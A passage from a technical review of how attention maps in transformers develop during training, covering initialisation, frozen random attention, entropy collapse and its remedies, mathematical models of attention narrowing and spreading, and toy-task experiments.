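The learnable mask was the most accurate on all three datasets, but it also adds parameters, so the first three rows are a better test of initialisation alone. Gains in those rows were between 1 and 2.4 points, except for the impulse start on ImageNet-100, which made almost no difference. Maps from the trained mask models kept the core of the local pattern but gradually included further positions.

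*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) compared conditioned initialisation with default and mimetic weights in five vision transformers on ImageNet. Conditioned initialisation gave the highest accuracy in every model and needed the fewest epochs. The gains from starting with local attention maps therefore do not prove that such maps are the best starting point.

### Attention that stays random

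If the query and key matrices stay at their random starting values, the model can't learn where to attend in the usual way. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama-based language models with this kind of restriction. In the first, Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices are frozen and everything else trains. In the second, MixiT, the attention map itself is random and fixed. Each position keeps its own vector and adds a mixture of the positions' vectors, using the same random weights for every input.

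| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated look-up, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu web text, perplexity | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers, accuracy | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets, accuracy | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
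| Memorising random pairs, bits per parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and must produce the second. The position of the answer changes between inputs, so a fixed attention map is of little use. The repeated look-up task requires several such steps in a row. Arithmetic, bracket checking and sentiment classification don't need a map that depends on the input, because the feed-forward layers can compute the answer once information from different positions has been mixed. MixiT scores highly on these tasks, so a trained model's attention map shouldn't be assumed to explain its success on them.

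Frozen-QK did well on retrieval because its attention maps could still change. Queries and keys depend on the token vectors as well as the frozen matrices, and training still changes those vectors. Dong and colleagues found that the model formed an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. A first-layer head attended to the preceding token, and a second-layer head used the result to find the answer. Informative attention maps can therefore develop even if the query and key matrices stay at their random initial values.

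Learned query and key weights still help. Frozen-QK had higher perplexity than the standard model on both text collections, and its retrieval accuracy fell faster as the number of pairs increased. Dong and colleagues prove that one layer with frozen random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded domain, given enough heads and a large enough feed-forward network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model of practical size will learn such a function.

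Query and key weights play different roles when they are trained. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) tracked both across random seeds and initialisation schemes. With every scheme, queries came to occupy more dimensions during training, while specialisation of the keys was closely linked to sharper attention.

### Entropy collapse during training

A model that starts with nearly even attention can still develop the extremely sharp attention of Giorlandino and Goldt's large-β models later in training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in a vision transformer. When they doubled the default learning rate, it fell to nearly zero throughout the model and training diverged. They also saw low entropy alongside unstable training in translation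 and speech models.

To test whether falling attention entropy could cause unstable training, Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all attention scores by ten during training. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, this reduced entropy to nearly zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less severely and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower than without the intervention. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss, which crossed the threshold for stable training only after the early intervention. Starting with large query and key weights is similar to making this change at step 0.

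Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on entropy. Let S be the product of the largest singular value of the query-key product and that of the matrix of dot products between tokens, and let b = exp(−S√(T/(T − 1))). Then every row satisfies

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)b) + S√(T(T − 1)) b / (1 + (T − 1)b).

For 1,024 tokens, the lowest possible entropy is about 6.4 nats when S = 5 but only 0.5 when S = 10. Moderate growth in the weights can therefore remove almost all protection against collapse. This minimum is a worst case, so actual attention maps may remain much more diffuse.

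σReparam, a proposed remedy for entropy collapse, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a single learned number. The model can still have large weights, but their overall size changes in a more controlled way. In a test of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, the ordinary model diverged in seven. With σReparam, the model converged in all eight, averaging 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and its attention entropy did not collapse.

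*QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in the lengths of query and key vectors can reinforce itself. A query's length scales all the scores in its row, so longer queries give sharper attention maps. A key's length affects how strongly its token attracts attention from all queries. If attending to a token reduces the loss, training can lengthen its key. The token then receives more attention and therefore larger gradients, which can also lengthen the related queries.

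Query-key normalisation limits this growth by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before computing the scores. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method has become common in large language models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. If the vectors have 128 components and no further learned scaling, each score must lie between −11.3 and 11.3.

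This range still permits sharp attention. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that for one of N tokens to receive a weight of at least 1 − ε, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least ln((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). Putting 90% of the weight on one of 1,024 tokens requires a difference of at least 9.1, well within the 22.6 available. In practice, normalisation also includes learned scaling factors. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) tracked the maximum score in a 400-million-parameter language model with normalised queries and keys. The score rose early in training, then levelled off as these factors grew slowly.

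Another control, clipping, shrinks a head's query and key weights only when the head's maximum score exceeds a threshold, as in the language model Kimi K2. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tested thresholds of 30 and 100. At a low learning rate, clipping performed about as well as the other controls, but at high rates it was unstable. Query-key normalisation and a method that controls the learning rate both kept maximum scores down. In *QK-Normed MLA*, the clipped model's maximum score fluctuated near the threshold, and its gradients had more large spikes than the normalised model's.

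The maximum attention score is only indirect evidence about entropy. If every score in a row is 30, the attention weights are equal, but a row with one score of 10 and 1,023 scores of 0 puts about 96% of the weight on one position. Clipping scores at 30 can therefore prevent extreme values and still leave attention highly concentrated.

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of training with low-precision arithmetic, provides the best evidence that clipping can stop a collapse already under way. It compared interventions applied at the same step of two failing runs. Clipping the query-key scores restored healthy training in both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. An adjustment inside the softmax did not, and the losses were 6.45 and 8.07. A cap inside the softmax worked only if it also reduced the gradients reaching the queries and keys, which suggests that those gradients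 caused the failure.

Normalisation removes useful information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model but by only 0.00012 in the normalised one, where little length information remained. In models with 7 billion parameters, they placed a relevant passage among distracting text. The ratio measuring how strongly attention favoured the passage was 0.272 with standard attention and 0.238 with normalisation. Final training losses were almost the same, at 2.25 and 2.24, so the standard model did not need normalisation to train in this case.

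*Learning Less Is More* instead slows the learning of query and key weights in the upper layers, so low-entropy attention appears there later. It argues that these layers otherwise specialise too early, before their input vectors are mature, and that this harms language-model training.

### How long the starting pattern lasts

| Experiment | Starting pattern | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer TinyStories models, large β | Sharp, random | Sharp to the end of one pass through the data |
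| DeiT | Nearly even, random | Replaced by more local attention within a few epochs |
| ConViT | Local | Some heads in layers 1 to 5 after 300 epochs |
| ConViT without gates | Local | Still in place after 300 epochs |
| Mimetic start, CIFAR-10 | Strong diagonal | Similar maps in early layers after 100 epochs |
| Frozen-QK | Random | Replaced by informative maps on retrieval |
| MixiT | Random | Unchanged by design |

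ConViT needed its gate to move away from its convolution-like starting state. d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained a version without the gate, which added the position and content scores before a single softmax. The position scores were so large that the content scores hardly affected the attention map, and the model stayed convolution-like. This version was ahead of DeiT early in training, but DeiT later overtook it by using content.

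Ma and colleagues measured persistence more directly, in four-layer models that processed strings of 15 bits. They stored the same pattern either in the query and key weights or in a mask, then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial and current attention maps, which is 0 if nothing has changed. A map that moves from a single token to an even spread over all 15 has a divergence of ln 15 ≈ 2.7. Across four tasks, the divergence for patterns in the query and key weights was between 1.4 and 4.5 after 10 epochs, and ended between 2.2 and 2.9 after 90. For patterns in the mask, it ended between 0.01 and 0.21. At the start, the query-key models had matched the intended pattern about as well as the mask models on three tasks and better on the fourth.

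Query and key weights have to respond to the input's content as well as produce the initial pattern, so learning about content can overwrite that pattern. The mask is used only for the pattern. Its starting values also protect it, because open entries began at +20 and closed ones at −20. An open entry can fall to 10 with almost no effect on the attention map, and a closed entry can rise to −10 and still leave its token with very little weight.

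## Mathematical models of how training narrows and spreads attention

Training can overwrite the pattern that an attention map starts with, and several mathematical models describe the pattern that replaces it. In the simplest, attention only narrows, until nearly all the weight in a row falls on one token. In two others, it narrows first and then spreads out again. All of them use a simplified transformer so that the equations of training can be solved. Most also replace the separate steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are extremely small.

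### Why attention narrows

Suppose a model's output is a weighted average of fixed numbers uⱼ, one per token, where uⱼ measures how strongly token j on its own would push the prediction towards the correct answer. Raising token j's attention score changes the output in proportion to

aⱼ (uⱼ − ū),

where ū is the current weighted average. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of tokens that are more useful than average and lowers the others. It keeps doing so as long as any weight remains on a less useful token.

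Take two tokens whose usefulness differs by g, and a loss that falls in proportion to the output. If their scores start equal and training changes the scores directly, the better token's lead x after time t satisfies

sinh x + x = gt.

The better token has 90% of the weight when gt is about 6.6, 99% at 54 and 99.9% at 506. The attention map keeps narrowing, but more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks along with the weight left on the other token.

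In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for scores that come from keys and a query. In their main model, one learned query vector p, such as that of a [CLS] token, attends to the tokens of an input, and a fixed linear classifier turns the attention output into one of two labels. Training changes only p. The results require small training steps and a loss that falls smoothly as the output moves towards the right label.

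Their global theorem also assumes that each input has one best token and that its other tokens are all equally useful. The length of p then grows without limit from any starting point. If there is only one training input, p also converges to the max-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest p that satisfies

p · (k_best − kⱼ) ≥ 1 for every other token j.

The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers that put their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. As p lengthens in this direction, the gap between the best token's score and the other tokens' scores grows in proportion, and the best token's attention weight approaches 1.

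When usefulness varies freely among the tokens, the starting point matters more. Tarzanagh and colleagues call a token locally optimal if it is more useful than its closest rivals, the tokens that only just satisfy the inequality above. If p starts long enough and close enough to the direction that selects such tokens, attention ends up entirely on them, even if the same input contains a more useful token. A long p makes the attention map sharp, so the theorem suggests one way a sharp start could last. Sharp starts did last in Giorlandino and Goldt's runs with large β, but those models do not meet the theorem's assumptions.

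Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a standard vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and tracked the [CLS] row of the attention map, averaged over 12 heads. The map was dense and random at first and gradually concentrated on fewer patches. The effective number of patches, 1/Σaⱼ², fell as the last layer's query-key weights grew, which fits the theory. Because the map is an average over heads, it doesn't show whether each head settled on a single patch.

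In the calculations so far, each token's usefulness stays fixed. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, let training change it. Their model multiplies a learned matrix of value vectors by the softmax of a learned list of scores, and they train both under a logistic loss. Apart from common factors, the usefulness and the score s of each token then change as

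duⱼ/dt ∝ aⱼ and dsⱼ/dt ∝ aⱼ (uⱼ − ū).

A token with more attention gets larger updates to its value vector, which makes it more useful and so raises its attention score. Attention starts exactly even, so the random starting values decide the outcome. Varre and colleagues prove that the token with the highest initial usefulness ends up with all the attention weight. The guaranteed convergence is very slow, because their bound on the other tokens' relative weights falls only as one over the logarithm of training time.

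An even attention map would have solved this task just as well, because the value vectors could have adapted to it. A sharp map in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the task needed one. Varre and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the joint training of scores and values, not to the softmax alone, and find the same tendency with a squared loss.

### Narrowing that almost stops

None of these models involves language, where some words are common and others rare. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies next-token prediction with a one-layer transformer that has no position encodings and no skip connection. It assumes that texts are very long, so that each token's share of the context equals its probability, and that the decoder, the layer that turns the attention output into a prediction, learns much faster than attention does. Both start with all weights at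 zero, so attention is initially even across positions.

In their data, each possible next token n has its own distribution P(l | n) of context tokens l. The last token of the text is the query. Several next tokens can follow the same query, so the model has to use the context to choose between them. A context token is distinct if it occurs with only one next token, and common if it occurs with several, as a word like "the" would in English text.

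The total attention that goes to all copies of token l is proportional to

P(l | n) exp(z_l),

where z_l is the attention score of that token for the query. Even when all scores are equal, a token that appears twice as often gets twice as much attention in total.

Tian and colleagues prove that the scores of distinct tokens rise, while the score of a common token falls if there is only one such token. With several common tokens, the conditions are more complicated. Distinct tokens also compete with each other. If A is the most frequent of them and B is another, the ratio R between their total attention satisfies

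R² − 1 = (R₀² − 1) exp(2 × the rise in A's score),

provided the common tokens are losing attention. Suppose A's score has risen by 1. If A was twice as frequent as B, the ratio has gone from 2 to about 4.8. If it was only 10% more frequent, the ratio has gone from 1.1 to 1.6. Attention therefore drops the rarest companions of the query first and takes longer to separate tokens of similar frequency. This gradual elimination is the "scan" of the title.

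Random starting scores can change the order. A token that is half as frequent as another makes up the difference if its initial score is higher by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Ordinary starting weights produce much smaller differences, so frequency usually determines the order unless the tokens are about equally frequent. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is one reason to have several heads, since each starts with different scores and can end up with a different combination of tokens.

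The "snap" comes from the decoder. As its predictions improve, the error signal that reaches the attention scores gets weaker. With K possible next tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and a decoder learning rate η, the change comes at about

t₀ ≈ 2K ln M / η

training steps. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5, this is about 280 steps. Before then, the growth factor exp(2 × the rise in A's score) increases roughly as a power of time, and afterwards only logarithmically. Tian and colleagues describe the result as an almost fixed combination of tokens instead of a single winner. Strictly, the factor in their formula still grows without limit, so the map is frozen only for practical purposes. The formula is also an estimate for a simplified case with one common token.

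When the decoder learns faster, attention freezes earlier and ends up less concentrated. Both effects appeared in a simulation with 30 tokens and two possible next tokens when the decoder's learning rate was raised from 1 to 10 and attention's was kept at 1. On WikiText-2, a smaller version of WikiText-103, first-layer attention in one-layer and three-layer transformers became sparse and then froze, even at a constant learning rate. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps and is standard for language models, different learning rates led attention to different subsets of the distinct tokens in the simulation. The theory does not cover this behaviour.

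### Tying attention to the next layer

A transformer block usually has a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, after attention. In *JoMA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) added this network and a skip connection to the analysis. They treat the attention scores as free parameters and keep the token embeddings fixed, at right angles to each other. They assume that the average error signals from the layers above stay constant during training.

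Let v_kl be the weight that connects token l to hidden unit k of the feed-forward network. The easiest case is what they call exp attention, which uses exp(z) as the softmax does but divides by a constant instead of the row's sum. Each weight's gradient is an average of the error signal times the attention on token l. The gradient for the token's attention score z_l contains the same average, multiplied by v_kl and added up over the hidden units, so

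dz_l/dt = Σₖ v_kl (dv_kl/dt).

The right-hand side is the rate of change of ½ Σₖ v_kl². Integrating gives

z_l = ½ Σₖ v_kl² + c,

where c is zero if everything starts at zero. A token's attention score therefore grows with the squared weights that the next layer puts on it, whether those weights are positive or negative. The relation also contains a feedback loop. Larger weights raise the token's attention, and more attention speeds up the growth of its weights.

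For softmax attention, the formula has an extra term:

z = ½ Σₖ (vₖ² − ‖vₖ‖² b̄) + c,

where b̄ is the average attention for a given query. Deriving it requires b̄ to stay constant over time, which is an awkward assumption in a theory of how attention changes. Tian and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with a linear feed-forward layer, and the scores it predicted still correlated highly with the actual ones.

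If the hidden units are linear, the result is again that one token takes over. With one hidden unit and exp attention, the weight on each token grows as

dv/dt = Δ exp(v²/2).

The constant Δ combines how often the token appears with the query and how much it helps the prediction. Moving the exponential to the other side and integrating from v = 0 gives

√(π/2) · erf(v/√2) = Δt,

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For any two tokens, erf(v/√2)/Δ is therefore the same at all times. *JoMA* prints this invariant with erf(v/2), which doesn't solve the equation, although the qualitative conclusion is the same.

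Suppose two tokens have Δ values of 2 and 1. The stronger token's weight becomes infinite when its error function reaches 1. The weaker token's error function is then 0.5, so its weight stops at about 0.67 (the printed version would give 0.95). Most of the separation comes very late. If the stronger Δ is rescaled to 1, the stronger token's weight diverges at t ≈ 1.253. The factor exp(z) is only about twice as large for the stronger token as for the weaker one at t = 1, but more than 70 times as large by t = 1.25.

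The weights in this equation can become infinite in finite time, unlike those in a real model, because it has no softmax denominator to cap the attention on a token and its error signal doesn't shrink as predictions improve. The equation still shows how small differences in frequency or usefulness can lead to a very uneven attention map.

### When rarer tokens catch up

Practical feed-forward networks are nonlinear. A hidden unit with an activation such as ReLU responds to some inputs and not to others, so the average update for its weights changes as the weights do. Tian and colleagues consider a unit that has nearly aligned itself with one cluster of inputs. They hold the length of its weight vector at 1 and arrive at

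dvⱼ/dt ∝ (μⱼ − vⱼ) exp(vⱼ²/2).

The target μⱼ is larger for tokens that often occur with the query, and the vector of all targets also has length 1. Each weight now settles at a finite value, so the weights of frequent tokens stop growing and those of rarer tokens can catch up. In the paper's simulation, attention entropy falls while the model learns the tokens that often occur with the query, then rises as it learns the rarer ones.

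How far this goes depends on the difference in speed. Let δⱼ = 1 − vⱼ/μⱼ be the share of the distance that a weight still has to cover. Late in training, δⱼ shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to exp(μⱼ²/2), so the speeds of two tokens differ by a factor of

exp((μⱼ² − μₖ²)/2).

With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5. It can't exceed exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 if the target vector has length 1. The difference is even smaller early in training, because exp(v²/2) is close to 1 for both tokens. If we integrate the equation from zero, the rarer token has covered 49% of its distance when the frequent one has covered 50%, and 97% when the frequent one has covered 99%.

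The rebound in entropy is correspondingly small. With two tokens whose targets are 0.9 and 0.44, the gap between their attention scores overshoots its final value by well under 1%. Larger targets produce a longer lag. For example, targets of 2 and 1 give a speed factor of about 4.5. The theorem about relative speeds allows such values, but the equation's derivation assumes that the vector's length stays at 1. The theory therefore explains the direction of the change better than its size, and a large rebound in a real model would probably need an additional cause.

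Tian and colleagues argue that the order of learning is useful in a deep network. They model a text as a tree in which hidden topics generate subtopics and finally tokens. In a tree with L levels and strong links between them, two tokens whose nearest shared ancestor is H levels up occur together with a probability of about 1 − H/L. With ten levels, this is 0.9 for tokens that share a parent and 0.2 for tokens that meet only eight levels up. A lower layer can first combine the tokens that nearly always occur together. Higher layers can then connect these combinations, so the lower layer doesn't need to learn the weak links between individual tokens. This part of the argument is qualitative. In three-layer transformers trained on data from these trees, each hidden topic had at least one closely correlated hidden unit. The average correlations were 0.94 or more at the lowest level and mostly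 between 0.55 and 0.8 at the next.

The tests on real text give mixed support. In one-layer models trained from scratch on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, attention entropy fell and then rebounded, much as in the simulation. In deeper models, entropy followed this pattern in the top layers but stayed low in the bottom layers. At a high learning rate, attention became extremely sparse, as in *Scan and Snap*. The runs that followed the predicted fall and rebound had the lowest validation loss.

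Tian and colleagues also examined checkpoints of two families of public language models, OPT (2.7 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). They acknowledge that attention fell and rebounded less markedly in these models. The stable rank of the feed-forward network's first weight matrix showed this pattern more clearly in the top layers, but in the bottom layers the rank only fell. The theory links this rank to attention because weights on frequent tokens dominate the matrix until the other weights grow to match them. The rank is still indirect evidence about attention maps, since it can change for other reasons.

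### The focus-dilution cycle

*JoMA* keeps the embeddings fixed. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains them and finds a different reason for attention to spread out again. Its transformer has one layer and one head, with no position encoding, feed-forward network or skip connection. The attention output is a weighted average of the token embeddings themselves, and a single matrix turns it into predictions.

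The training data come from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability λ the current token repeats, and otherwise the next token is drawn at random, with probability πᵢ for token i. Token 1 is much more frequent than the others. All weights start very small, and the analysis uses gradient flow and assumes very long sequences and unlimited data.

**Condensation.** At first, only the embeddings and the output matrix change noticeably. The query and key weights have much smaller gradients because they affect the output only in combination with the other weights. If all weights have a typical size ε, the gradients are of order ε for the embedding and output weights and ε⁵ for the query and key weights, which is about 10,000 times smaller at ε = 0.1. Attention stays even, and the embeddings condense onto a single line, with lengths proportional to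 the tokens' frequencies. The model learns how common each token is and predicts the same distribution π whatever the current token.

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, had found the same order of events in a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward network and a two-class task. The other weights condensed first, while the query and key matrices barely changed. The query and key matrices then began to train, and a few directions came to dominate them. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse, referring to the weight matrices rather than the token representations.

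**Focus.** Once the model predicts the overall frequencies correctly, the embedding and output weights have no gradient left to follow. This state is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Near it, the query and key weights obey

dW_Q/dt = c ααᵀW_K and dW_K/dt = c ααᵀW_Q,

where α is the direction of the line that the embeddings share. Each matrix drives the growth of the other, so their components along α grow as exp(ct). Growing from size ε to size 1 takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/c. The rate c is proportional to λ, so there is no growth unless the current token helps to predict the next one. The model has no skip connection, and the current token can therefore influence the prediction only through the attention map.

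All embeddings lie on one line, so tokens differ only in the length of their embeddings. The attention score between tokens i and j is proportional to the product of their frequencies, πᵢπⱼ, so every query gives its highest score to the most frequent token. In one experiment, the four tokens had frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Uniform attention already puts 0.75 of the weight on copies of token 1, because they fill three quarters of the positions. If the scores are 10πᵢπⱼ, that share rises to 0.90 when token 2 is the query, and it approaches 1 as the scores keep growing.

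**Dilution.** As attention grows, the gradients of the embeddings change. Chen and colleagues prove that the embedding of token 1 and those of the other tokens must then move in opposite directions along the line, at an exponentially growing rate. In their experiments, the embedding of token 1 kept growing while the others shrank back.

Let γᵢ be the position of token i on the line and η the overall strength of attention, so that the score is ηγᵢγⱼ. When γᵢ shrinks for a rare token, all the scores in its row move closer together and its map becomes more even. The row of token 1 instead concentrates further on token 1. This fits the data, in which token 1 is a better predictor of itself than the other tokens are. The theorem establishes only the direction of the movements. A rare token's map spreads out only if γᵢ shrinks faster than η grows, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

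While all embeddings lie on one line, the model can separate token 1 from the rest, but it cannot separate the rare tokens from each other if they are equally frequent. Training then reaches a second impasse, where the gradients vanish and small departures from the line do not grow. A small difference in frequency between the rare tokens removes the impasse. For a case with three tokens and a difference of size d, Chen and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, departures from the line grow at a rate proportional to d, so halving d roughly doubles the time they take to develop. Movements along the line grow at a rate of at most order d², which is slower when d is small, so the embeddings leave the line and begin to separate the rare tokens.

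Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the same sequence can then start again among the remaining tokens. Their theorems cover only a single cycle, but they support the hypothesis with simulations. In a run with the four frequencies above, attention to token 1 rose for all queries between steps 350 and 550. After that, token 1 attended more to itself and the other tokens attended less to it. Later, the lengths of the embeddings rose and fell again as the model learned the next token. The stages appeared even though the run used Adam instead of plain gradient flow. However, the initial weights were unusually small. The vectors had 256 components, and the weights had a standard deviation of 1/256, compared with 1/16 under the common scaling by the square root of the width.

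Chen and colleagues then trained the same architecture on WikiText and TinyStories for one epoch, following a few very frequent tokens and a few of medium frequency. In a WikiText example, attention from the token "continue" was diffuse at first, then focused on the very frequent whitespace token, then spread out again before settling on "continue" itself. The whitespace token's embedding grew throughout, while others shrank back for a time. A short TinyStories sequence behaved similarly. The match was imperfect because even the most frequent tokens' embeddings occasionally shrank, which Chen and colleagues attribute to variation between batches.

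These checks show that the cycle can occur with natural text, but they use a few selected tokens in the simplified architecture. That architecture may also explain why "continue" ends up focusing on itself. It has no skip connection, so a token has to attend to itself to pass on its own identity.

### What the models can predict about a large transformer

| Model | What training changes | Starting attention | Predicted course |
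|---|---|---|---|
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | One query vector, in the gradient-descent theorems | Any, or already close to the final direction | Narrows onto one token per input |
| Varre and colleagues | Scores and values | Even | Narrows onto one token |
| *Scan and Snap* | Scores and a faster decoder | Even | Narrows, then almost freezes |
| *JoMA*, linear | Scores and feed-forward weights | Even | Narrows onto one token |
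| *JoMA*, nonlinear | Scores and feed-forward weights | Even | Narrows, then spreads somewhat |
| *Focus and Dilution* | Embeddings, output, query and key weights | Almost even | Narrows and spreads, possibly in cycles |

In every model in the table that starts with even attention, attention narrows first. None of them predicts that an ordinarily initialised transformer has sharp maps from the beginning. The last two also predict that attention spreads later. If so, a study whose first checkpoint comes after the initial narrowing could accurately describe its checkpoints as "sharp early, diffuse late" but miss the even maps that came before.

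*Scan and Snap* and *Focus and Dilution* differ on how attention to very common words changes. In *Scan and Snap*, a word like "the" loses attention from the start, because it occurs with many possible next tokens and doesn't help to choose between them. In *Focus and Dilution*, it gains attention first and loses it later. The difference comes from the embeddings. *Scan and Snap* gives every pair of tokens its own adjustable score, so attention can distinguish common words from useful ones immediately. In *Focus and Dilution*, small initial weights cause all the embeddings to line up, so attention can respond only to frequency. Larger initial weights would keep the embeddings more distinct, so a model with ordinary initialisation may skip some or all of the early focus on frequent tokens. Checking how closely the embeddings align in early checkpoints would help to decide which account applies.

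The two theories in which attention spreads again give different reasons for it. According to *JoMA*, tokens that appear less often with a given query gain attention as the feed-forward weights on them catch up. The focus-dilution theory instead predicts that the embeddings of rarer tokens shrink while their attention becomes more even. A rise in entropy fits both theories, so researchers would need to measure the weights and embeddings to tell them apart.

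In the cycle of focus and dilution, attention maps are less informative when they are more concentrated. During focus, every query gives more weight to the same frequent token. During dilution, the rare tokens' maps become more even, but they now differ between queries in ways that improve the predictions. In the max-margin model, by contrast, narrowing onto the best token makes the map more informative, unless attention converges to a token that is only locally optimal.

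The infinite limits in these theories are unlikely to occur in practice, because training ends after a finite time and many large models keep their scores within a range through query-key normalisation or clipping. Max-margin theory is more useful for its prediction that maps sharpen as the query-key weights grow, but it doesn't predict how quickly this happens in a large model, whose values, keys and feed-forward weights all change at once. The formula for the freeze in *Scan and Snap* gives a number of steps, but it assumes a small, fixed set of possible next tokens and a decoder that learns faster than attention.

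Apart from the qualitative argument in *JoMA*, the theories describe only one attention layer, so they can't predict how a change in one layer's attention map alters the next layer's inputs. Those that model language also leave out position encodings, so no head can learn to attend to the preceding token, although position patterns of this kind often form in stages. For the same reason, these models could explain attention to a frequent token such as a comma, but not attention to whatever token comes first.

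## Experiments on small models and tasks with a known answer

Nobody can say exactly which words a head should attend to in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model's attention map is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task whose answer depends on particular tokens. For example, if a model has to output the sum of two numbers in a list, a correct map puts its weight on those two numbers. Researchers can then measure how correct the map is at every training step, which they can't do with entropy alone.

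*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a simple score to measure attention. The model reads a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A" and has to output the label that followed the first A. The score is the attention weight on the correct label minus the weight on the incorrect one, so evenly spread attention scores 0. During training, accuracy stays near 50% for a while and then jumps to almost 100%, and the score rises at the same time.

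### Word links before attention

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of how models learn where to attend, in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with a softmax attention layer on top. In their account, attention starts uniform, and the model first learns which input words tend to occur with which output words. Once it has linked the German "Film" to the English "movie", attending to "Film" reduces the loss whenever "movie" is the correct output, so attention moves there.

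Snell and colleagues measured these links by calculating the probability that a model would give the correct output if it attended to only one input position. They did this for normally trained models and for models whose attention they had frozen at uniform. The table shows how often the position with the most attention in a normal model was among the top 5% of positions by this measure. The first three tasks are text classification and the others are translation.

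| Task | Links learned under uniform attention | Links in the normal model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 53% | 60% | 5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 63% | 5% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| Multi30k, English–German | 31% | 49% | 7% |
| IWSLT14, German–English | 36% | 55% | 7% |
| News, Italian–Portuguese | 29% | 52% | 6% |

A model that has never learned where to attend can therefore predict much of another model's attention, but the match is far from complete, especially in translation. On IWSLT14, a second normal model passed this level of agreement with the first when its word accuracy was 36%, about halfway to its final 67%.

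The account also predicts that attention should have trouble developing when the word links are hard to learn. Snell and colleagues tested this with the seemingly trivial task of copying a list of 40 words. Every list contained the same 40 words in a different order, so each input word occurred with each output word equally often, and the model could not use these counts to match them. It failed to learn the task on some of the 20 random seeds. When the 40 words were drawn from a set of 60, the counts became informative and the model learned every time.

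Initialisation decided which runs on the hard version succeeded. Snell and colleagues called a head good if a model with only that head learned the task from the head's starting weights, and bad otherwise. Models with eight bad heads usually failed, but one good head among the eight was enough for success. Eight randomly initialised heads were very likely to include a good one. A single head can represent the solution, so the extra heads helped by giving training more starting points.

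Word links are not always enough, however. The model learned to copy within 300 steps but always failed to learn to rearrange 40 words in one fixed random order, although the links were the same in both tasks. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's built-in bias towards attention that moves steadily through the text. They also constructed a case in which the word with the strongest link should get no attention. That word gives the correct output a probability of 1/3, and two others give it less than 0.01 each. These two favour different wrong answers, so mixing them equally cancels the errors and raises the probability of the correct output to about 0.86.

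The same order of learning appears in transformers. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on strings of characters. Most characters followed the pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, but a few trigger characters had a different successor in each string, which the model could identify only from earlier in that string. The models learned the common pairs quickly and formed an induction head later. In a simplified version, the query and key weights learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned which character to output for each attended character. The matrix could learn this while attention was nearly uniform. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) also found that the output layer learned before attention when the task was to recognise a formal language.

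### Why the loss stays flat

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated how long this first stage lasts in a toy model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d components, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model learns one attention score per position and a weight matrix. Let w be the matrix's progress towards the correct function and x the last position's lead in attention score. Both start at 0, and near the start of training they follow

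dw/dt = (1 + x) / (√d T) and dx/dt = w / (√d T).

The lead x cannot grow until w has grown. If we measure time in units of √d T and call it s, the solution is

w = sinh s and x = cosh s − 1.

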